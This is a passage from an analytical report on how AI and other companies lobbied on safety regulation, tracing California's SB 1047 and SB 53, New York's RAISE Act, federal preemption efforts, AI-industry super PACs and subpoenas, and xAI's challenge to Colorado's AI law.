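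In an August 2024 version of the paper, Leippold and colleagues reported that companies had recently tried to camouflage their climate lobbying. If so, researchers who search the reports for climate words will miss some of it, quite possibly the part companies most want to hide.

### Companies that have to declare their position

Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, New Jersey and Wisconsin require organisations to declare their position on each bill they lobby on. *Walking the CSR Talk in Politics*, by He, Henisz and colleagues, uses these declarations to test whether companies support in politics what they write about in their annual shareholder reports. It covers 238 companies from 2015 to 2020 and compares each company with itself in other years.

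When a company wrote more about the environment, it declared neither more support for environmental causes nor more opposition to them. Writing more about social issues was associated with less declared support for social causes, but only when the researchers counted "undecided" as opposition.

Even declared positions have to be interpreted. A 2020 Colorado bill would have raised fees for electric vehicles. Tesla opposed it, but Rivian, another electric vehicle maker, declared itself undecided. Lobbyists told the researchers that "undecided" usually means mild opposition. The researchers also had to judge whether each bill would help the environment. They went by the politics of its sponsors, so they counted support for a liberal legislator's environmental bill as support for the environment.

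What companies said matched their lobbying more closely when their boards had to oversee political activity. This oversight may make lobbyists stick to what the company has promised. But a company that starts to take its promises more seriously may also give its board this job, and He and colleagues do not claim to have shown which came first.

*Corporate Climate Lobbying*, HKU Business School's summary of research by Leippold and colleagues, describes a similar gap between companies' public statements about reaching net zero and their lobbying, including through trade associations. A sustainability report, or a shareholder report full of environmental language, is therefore weak evidence of what a company wants from legislators.

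### Activities that rise together

Lobbying and voluntary effort can be complements even when they have opposite aims. In Grey's model, a company might cut its emissions and then lobby for a cap so that its rivals have to follow. A car maker might patent a cleaner engine while lobbying to delay the rule that would force it to sell one. The two companies could have the same number of patents and the same lobbying budget, although one supports regulation and the other opposes it. A total for AI election spending in 2026 would similarly combine money that rival groups spent on opposite sides.

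Lobbying spending on opposing sides does not necessarily cancel out. Meng and Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying lowered the main 2009 climate bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

None of these studies shows that a threat of regulation moved money from safety to politics, and most do not measure a threat. In Delmas and colleagues' sample, the number of companies lobbying on climate rose from 54 in 2006 to 160 in 2009, as Congress came closer to passing a bill. This suggests that the threat drew companies into politics. But nobody recorded whether the same companies spent less on cutting emissions, and the main calculations removed any change that affected all companies in the same year. To detect a shift, researchers would need each company's budget for both activities before and after a bill appeared, and the same figures for similar companies that the bill did not cover.

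The amounts spent also make it unlikely that lobbying diverts much money from safety work. The listed companies that lobbied in the sample of Kwon and colleagues spent an average of $1.1 million a year on lobbying and had average assets of $16.4 billion. On climate alone, Leippold and colleagues put the average at $267,000 a year against stricter policy and $195,000 in favour. These figures leave out state lobbying, advertising and most spending through trade associations, but even several times as much would be small for companies of this size. If political fights do weaken safety work at large companies, it is probably by taking up senior managers' time or changing whose advice those managers follow, and lobbying reports do not record either.

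## The first fight over a state AI safety bill, 2023 to September 2024

Lobbying reports seldom show whether a company supports or opposes a bill, but in 2024 leading AI companies gave their views on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in letters. Several had already promised governments much of what the bill would have required, so the letters show how companies reacted when a legislature tried to turn their voluntary safety commitments into law.

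### Promises to governments

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The companies were to make sure their products were safe before releasing them. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* reported that an executive order and bipartisan legislation on AI were in preparation. The companies therefore faced the threat of regulation before anyone knew what the rules would be.

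In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, documents in which an AI developer says which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it, according to Tech Monitor (2024).

People already had some reason to doubt such promises. At an earlier summit, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of them had not yet given the British government's testers that access.

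### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline of the bill in September 2023 and introduced it in February 2024. The early version required a developer to make a "positive safety determination" before training a model. Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains that to do this, the developer had to reasonably believe that the model would not have a hazardous capability or come close to having one.

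By June the bill had changed a good deal. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), it covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The committee estimated that this computing threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used. Wiener had added the cost threshold to exempt start-ups.

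The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers had duties at each stage:

- Before training a model, they had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, which was much like a safety framework.
- Before releasing it, they had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and add reasonable safeguards. They could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2028 they would also need a certificate from an outside auditor first.
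- After release, they had to certify each year that they were complying and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The state's Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. The bill also protected employees who reported violations and created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers. The state Senate approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 1.

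### What the companies asked for

Meta objected in June, when its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told legislators that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", as quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

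The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, campaigned publicly against the bill. On 1 July, Wiener (2024) complained about the letters, podcasts, social media posts and website that the firm and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had produced. More than 130 start-up founders signed Y Combinator's letter. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August with a long list of objections and warned that constitutional challenges would "mire" the law in litigation.

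OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter on 21 August and asked for no amendments. Wiener said the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI did not object to the safety duties themselves, though it did object to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction.

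Some critics wanted to amend the bill rather than defeat it. The open-source organisations Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) said they supported the goal of responsible development but wanted a bill that would not harm open-source developers. Anthropic (2024) made the most specific requests, in a letter of 23 July that said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if legislators made all the changes it listed. It wanted the bill to hold a company liable if poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe, rather than have the state judge in advance whether the precautions were good enough.

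Legislators amended the bill in mid-August. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was about halfway between the original and what it had suggested:

| Anthropic's request in July | Anthropic's account of the bill in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency got some of its powers and could set binding requirements for auditors |
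| Before any harm occurs, let the state act only on missing or false protocols or an imminent catastrophe | Much narrower powers, but the Attorney General could still ask a court to enforce any part of the bill |
| Make the quality of a company's protocol count when a court decides liability for a catastrophe | Adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Not adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Not adopted |
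| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |

The amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, which Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had criticised. Wiener said he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Anthropic's letter probably prompted some of these changes, though Wiener had already told a Y Combinator audience that he was open to dropping the Division.

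Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. This helped Wiener but was not an endorsement.

Anthropic asked for narrower whistleblower protections, which fits poorly with the idea that a company sympathetic to regulation will also want to strengthen its internal safety advocates. It said the clause was so broad that employees might leak trade secrets over matters barely related to catastrophic risk. It wanted protection only for reports that a company had lied about its protocol or broken it, and none for contractors. Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about these protections in their letters, according to The Markup. Some of the people the clause would have protected, employees at Meta, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter supporting the bill, as Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter in Support of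 California AI* reported.

Anthropic had predicted that a leaner bill would win wider support, but there is little sign that it did. On 19 August, Democratic members of Congress from California acknowledged the amendments but still found "substantial problems", in a letter posted by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). OpenAI announced its opposition two days later. The Assembly passed the bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. The Senate approved the amended version the next day by 30 to 9, with more senators opposed than had voted against the stronger version in May.

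Spending totals would add little to the evidence from the letters, because companies that lobby in California report their total lobbying spending and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill.

### State or federal rules

OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable models. It said that federal agencies have the expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would compete with them for the few available specialists. It also said that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. A business coalition led by CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, had made a similar argument in March.

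OpenAI's view that the federal government should make the rules is reasonable, but no federal rule was available. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. By its description, they would have backed a federal AI safety institute, given researchers access to computing and other resources, and taught workers about AI. None of these measures would have required a company to test a model.

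In a letter to Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat who opposed the bill, Wiener (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing AI developers. Altman did so in US Senate testimony in May 2023. SB 1047 did not require a licence. Wiener also wrote that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data".

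OpenAI may sincerely have preferred a strict federal law to a milder state one. But in 2024, defeating the state bill would leave the company with neither law. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security questions, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

### Open models and start-ups

Some developers release open models, which anyone can download and modify. Meta's Llama models were the best-known American example, with more than 300 million downloads. Meta argued that developers would be less willing to release such models if they feared being blamed for what other people did with them. Start-ups that build on free models would then suffer even if the bill did not apply to them.

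The Assembly committee strongly supported the bill, but its analysis partly supports Meta's argument. The original developer remained responsible for modified versions of a model until someone had retrained it using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that brought a model under the bill. But OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through so much retraining by others: "It is not clear that this is possible." Its solution was to let the Frontier Model Division change the threshold from 2027.

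The problem would have affected few models at first. The largest Llama model of July 2024 took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Meta's next generation might well have exceeded that threshold.

Andreessen Horowitz made a weaker case that the bill would cover start-ups directly. It noted that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill counted the cost of training one model, not the money raised. It also said that at least three existing models exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to retraining a model the bill already covered, and those three had been trained from scratch. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the bill counted them as developers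 only if they did that much retraining.

Wiener also gave a simplified account of the bill. He told the two investment firms that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. By the committee's account, an imminent threat to public safety was enough. He also described the new liability as much narrower than developers' existing liability under ordinary negligence law. That may be true, but the bill added to existing law, so developers would have had more liability than before.

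Wiener was right that Y Combinator had misled founders by telling them they could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz made a better argument against the perjury provision. It said lawyers would tell executives to list every conceivable risk, so the state would learn very little from the resulting certificates.

### Turning promises into law

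Wiener's main reply to the companies was that they had already agreed to do the safety tests. The bill would make the tests a legal duty, so that a company could not drop them after a change of leadership or under pressure from competitors. The British testers' lack of access supports his point that voluntary promises are unreliable.

But the bill also went well beyond the promises by adding fines, a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and whistleblower protections. A company that meant to keep its promises could still object to these new burdens. Anthropic's leaders, for example, had spent months drafting its safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. A company can fix ambiguities in its own framework, but it would need legislators to amend a statute.

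Even so, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill was probably a "feasible compliance burden" for companies like itself. OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, so the burden of writing and following one can't fully explain why they opposed the bill. They may have feared liability or stricter versions of the bill in other states.

Anthropic somewhat resembles the company in Grey's model that lobbies for rules to burden its rivals, since it told Newsom that some companies still had no framework and that it wanted incentives for safety "across the industry". But OpenAI and Google would have gained the same advantage over those companies and still did not support the bill.

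OpenAI cited its White House commitments as evidence that Washington was already dealing with the problem, much as Union Carbide had used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Wiener cited the same commitments to argue that his bill required little. They did not stop the bill in the legislature, and they made it harder for companies to say that safety testing was impossible. This fits the experiments in which voluntary programmes weakened support for strict rules but could strengthen support for modest ones.

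### The governor's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

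Newsom rejected two of the opponents' main arguments. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, had called the harms "entirely theoretical" in a joint letter requesting the veto. Newsom wrote that he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI with national security implications, and said a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

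If Newsom's stated reasons for the veto were his real ones, OpenAI got the result it wanted, but its arguments did not persuade him. Wiener's concession to start-ups may even have hurt the bill's chances, because the $100 million test narrowed it in the way Newsom criticised. But a governor who wanted to please the industry could have written the same veto message. It opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Newsom had already warned in May that the state could put itself in "a perilous position" by regulating too much.

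The threat of regulation continued after the veto. Newsom had signed more than a dozen narrower AI bills in the previous month, and he convened a group of experts whose work led to a successor bill, SB 53.

### Whether the bill improved safety work

Three leading developers published safety frameworks in the year before the Assembly vote: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic published its framework in the same month as Wiener's outline, after months of drafting, so SB 1047 can't have prompted it. OpenAI's came after the outline but before the bill itself. Google DeepMind published its framework while the bill was in the Senate and a few days before the Seoul summit. Either could have prompted it, but the summit seems likelier because companies promised there to publish such frameworks.

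The European Union's AI Act may also have played a part. Its threshold was 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's. A developer worried about regulation had more reason to prepare for that law than for a state bill the governor might veto.

Months of debate in California did not get every company to publish a framework. Meta had made the White House and Seoul promises, but it was not among the four companies whose frameworks Anthropic listed in July. The bill may have led companies to make safety improvements they did not announce, but they give it little credit in their published frameworks. The letters contain no sign that any company cut safety work to fund the fight.

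## Federal preemption and the state AI laws of 2025

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that the federal government should regulate the most capable AI models. In early 2025 the White House invited suggestions for a national AI plan, which gave companies a chance to describe the federal rules they wanted.

OpenAI's reply of 13 March, signed by its vice-president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025), proposed that companies could tell the federal government about AI risks on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, those that did would be protected from state rules on the security of frontier models, and OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in the states that year, and argued that such laws would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. It acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override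 state laws.

OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have removed the state rules without replacing them with any binding safety duty. This makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted a strict federal law instead of a state one, which still seemed possible in 2024. However, President Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI policy in January, and OpenAI may have asked only for what it thought the new administration would accept. Google also wanted federal policy to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", according to TechTarget.

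### The ten-year ban

Republicans in Congress soon proposed a much broader ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in the president's tax and spending bill. The House passed it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas led a rewrite to meet the chamber's rules, according to Inside Privacy. The new version tied the ban to $500 million of broadband money.

The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and the White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). IAPP reported that the trade association TechNet argued a pause would help Congress write national rules.

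According to The Markup (2025), a few Republicans objected that the ban would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. Anthropic opposed it too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so fast, and that Congress should make companies disclose their safety testing.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a compromise with Cruz and then backed out of it, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. She and the Democrat Maria Cantwell proposed an amendment to remove the ban, and the Senate passed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Cruz voted for removal once the compromise collapsed. But the companies lost, and nearly 100 state AI laws stayed in force.

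### California's second attempt

In June 2025, the experts Governor Newsom had convened after vetoing SB 1047 recommended making companies disclose more about risks, partly because tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking. Scott Wiener based his new bill, SB 53, on their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control,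 or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. Unlike SB 1047, the law doesn't prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models.

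Legislators weakened the bill considerably before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes, which included these:

- They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, although the governor's experts had stressed outside evaluation.
- They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.
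- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.
- They narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model, for instance, only if the theft leads to death or injury.
- They barred cities and counties from making their own rules on the subject.

The last change resembles the state laws that tobacco companies sought to override local smoking rules, though on a much smaller scale. San Francisco Public Press reports that lobbyists had complained to Wiener about early drafts. The legislature refused to release records of its contacts with the industry, so it is unclear which company asked for what.

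### Why the companies reacted differently

In 2024 Anthropic had said only that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. It supported SB 53 outright, and in its letter it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

Anthropic had less reason to object to SB 53, which gave it three things that legislators had refused in 2024: 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours, no identity checks on cloud-computing customers, and narrower whistleblower protections. A company can support regulation and still work hard to limit what it requires, and Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill, according to San Francisco Public Press.

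OpenAI did not repeat its open opposition of 2024. But it wrote to Newsom asking California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice for AI (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small non-profit that sponsored the bill, argued that this could have exempted OpenAI from the main requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had not opposed SB 53 and had only offered "comments for harmonization with other standards" (quoted in The Decoder).

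Both descriptions could be accurate. A company that had joined the European code would still have had safety duties, but to the EU rather than to California. A voluntary agreement with a federal agency might have required much less. The final law includes a narrow version of the idea, which lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own if that standard is about as strict or stricter.

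Google, Meta and OpenAI had all criticised SB 1047 in letters, but none appears on the committee's list of supporters and opponents of SB 53. The trade associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They complained that it ignored small developers whose models might be just as dangerous, an objection that had been one of Newsom's reasons for vetoing SB 1047. They also wanted companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty.

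The companies may have been quieter because SB 53 required less of them, or because they now hoped that Congress would override it. The letter from the trade associations suggests that some of the opposition had moved to these groups, where it was less visible.

### What SB 53 added to existing practice

Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The text of the law agrees in part. It states that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Going through the main duties one by one shows where the law followed practice and where it went further:

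| Duty | Before the law | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had one or something similar | A penalty for not following it, and 30 days to publish and justify any major change |
| Report on each new model | Companies published "model cards" that varied widely in detail | Minimum contents and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
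| Incident reports | California had no system for receiving them | A report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from models used inside the company | California had no system for receiving assessments | A confidential summary to the state, normally every three months |
| Protection for whistleblowers | State law protected employees who reported illegal conduct | Protection for safety staff who report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no law, and an anonymous channel inside large companies |

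The law's provisions on frameworks and model reports clearly followed what companies were already doing. Companies' voluntary efforts didn't prevent regulation, but they may have shaped it by giving legislators practices to copy.

Making a voluntary promise binding is still a real change. In its letter, Anthropic repeated Wiener's 2024 argument that competition could tempt companies to cut back on safety if their promises stayed voluntary. The law may also protect internal safety advocates, who can now tell managers that ignoring the framework is illegal.

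In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without following its own framework. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its tests and internal experts supported its decision. Calvin replied that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous when they were not.

The dispute points to a weakness in this kind of law. SB 53 doesn't require a specific level of safety, so a company that fears a penalty can write a vaguer framework. The penalty is also small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

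### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as RAISE. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored it. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it and could ask for changes as a condition of signing.

By December the final version looked much more like California's law. The table compares the two versions of RAISE with SB 53, using Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* for the amended text:

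| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | SB 53 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Same as SB 53 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
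| Theft of a model | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower protections | None | Yes | None |

Companies and investors had lobbied hard in the meantime. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying spending on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $100,000 on online advertisements and sent text messages warning that RAISE would destroy jobs. Gounardes suggested to San Francisco Public Press that the messages exaggerated the bill's effects.

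In early December Hochul struck the text of the RAISE bill and substituted a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The investor Ron Conway, who opposed RAISE, and the industry group Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her, The American Prospect reported. But the bill's supporters had raised money for her too. In October Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election campaign, so donations alone don't explain her decision.

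Hochul's draft also went further than Tech:NYC had asked, according to unnamed sources in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. They said the group had preferred some of the wording in RAISE. Hochul explained in her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She may also have wanted the same rules as California. SB 53 gave her a ready-made alternative that a governor of her own party had already signed.

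The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a requirement for more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee developers, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). Bores said this proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". The office matters because it can add reporting requirements later. The short deadline matters less than it appears to, because companies will have fewer incidents to report under the narrower definition of an incident.

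Hochul signed the act on 19 December, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws is now weaker, at least for frontier safety, because the two best-known laws require nearly identical frameworks and reports.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, opponents of state AI laws launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with about $100 million. RAISE was then on its way to Hochul, and California's legislature was still considering SB 53. The super PAC's backers included Andreessen Horowitz, Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. An affiliated group, Build American AI, ran advertisements for a single national AI law. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own, mostly to support California candidates friendly to the technology industry, according to a Politico report that San Francisco Public Press cites.

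The super PAC's $100 million was a hundred times the maximum SB 53 penalty, so its backers were presumably worried about more than the bills then being debated. They had just lost the vote in Congress, and hundreds of other state bills were pending. A super PAC can also outlast any particular bill, which makes the next fight cheaper.

The spending is not evidence that companies were cutting safety work to pay for politics. Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm, and Brockman's money is not OpenAI's, although The Decoder described the super PAC as part of the company's growing political influence. The threat of regulation also did not have to become stricter to provoke this spending. SB 53 was much milder than SB 1047, but far more states were now considering AI bills.

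The super PAC chose Bores as its first target. He had announced in October that he was running for Congress in Manhattan, and in November Wired reported that the group was trying to defeat him. Gounardes said the opposition was "focused solely and wholly" on RAISE. According to Fox News, Bores described a $100 million campaign against him, but that was the group's entire fund, not its spending on his race.

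Defeating Bores would keep a likely supporter of regulation out of Congress, though it would not repeal RAISE. It might also make legislators in other states hesitate to sponsor a similar bill, and the threat of defeat alone could have that effect before anyone voted.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode, which had three full-time employees, also received one. So did the Midas Project, another supporter of SB 53, and its founder, Tyler Johnston. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

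OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was challenging its plan to restructure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Kwon said the brief, together with funding that Encode had not fully disclosed, raised legitimate questions about whether a competitor was behind the group. He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in a lawsuit.

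Calvin said that Musk did not fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In its subpoena, OpenAI demanded all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. Johnston said he would happily have told OpenAI that he had no money from Musk, but that the company wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Encode declined to hand over any documents, and Calvin said in October that OpenAI had not responded.

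OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask Encode about Musk, because Encode had taken a side in the case. That doesn't explain why it needed Calvin's messages about SB 53, a state bill. The Midas Project's subpoena, however, concerned OpenAI's restructuring, and the groups had criticised the company on both restructuring and regulation. The request to Calvin is therefore stronger evidence of a campaign against SB 53 than the subpoenas as a whole.

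Whatever OpenAI intended, a subpoena takes much more time and causes much more worry for a group of three people than for a company valued at half a trillion dollars, so it makes organising harder for supporters of regulation. SB 53 passed anyway, and Calvin kept quiet about the subpoena until Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want the dispute to distract from it. Some of OpenAI's own staff publicly criticised the subpoenas.

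### The December executive order

Having failed to get a ban through Congress, the Trump administration tried to restrain the states with the powers it already had. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which the president signed on 11 December, called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It gave several parts of the government instructions:

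- The Attorney General was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them.
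- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two presidential advisers were to draft a federal law to override state AI laws that conflicted with the order.

The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. But SB 53 and RAISE were also vulnerable to it, because both work mainly by requiring companies to disclose information. The order told the Commerce Department to identify laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment, and a federal disclosure standard could replace much of what the two states required.

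The draft law had to leave in place otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, the state government's own purchase and use of AI, and most data centre issues. The list of exceptions did not include frontier safety, though the advisers could add other topics later. The exceptions applied only to the draft law, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law, and agencies could still attach conditions to a state's grants because of one.

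## Elections, lawsuits and federal bills on AI in 2026

The Justice Department first acted against a state AI law in April 2026, four months after the president's executive order, when it joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against Colorado. Meanwhile, opponents of state AI laws were spending heavily on the congressional elections, and members of Congress were drafting federal rules.

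### xAI's lawsuits

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that made or used AI tools for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to disclose information about the tools and prevent discrimination, even if unintentional. xAI challenged the law in federal court on 9 April. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026), xAI argued that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's preferred viewpoints. It also cited due process, equal protection and the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

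The Justice Department's press release (2026) focused on equal protection. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. *xAI v. Weiser* (Gibson, 2026) summarises the argument that some disparities are inevitable, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems until the disparities disappear. None of these arguments relies on federal preemption, presumably because Congress had passed no AI law that Colorado's could conflict with. *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials complained publicly about "woke DEI ideology". The case is therefore a poor guide to how the department would treat a law on catastrophic risk.

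On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the law. Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the department in asking for a pause in the case, so xAI did not have to win an argument to get this. All three pointed out that legislators might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*.

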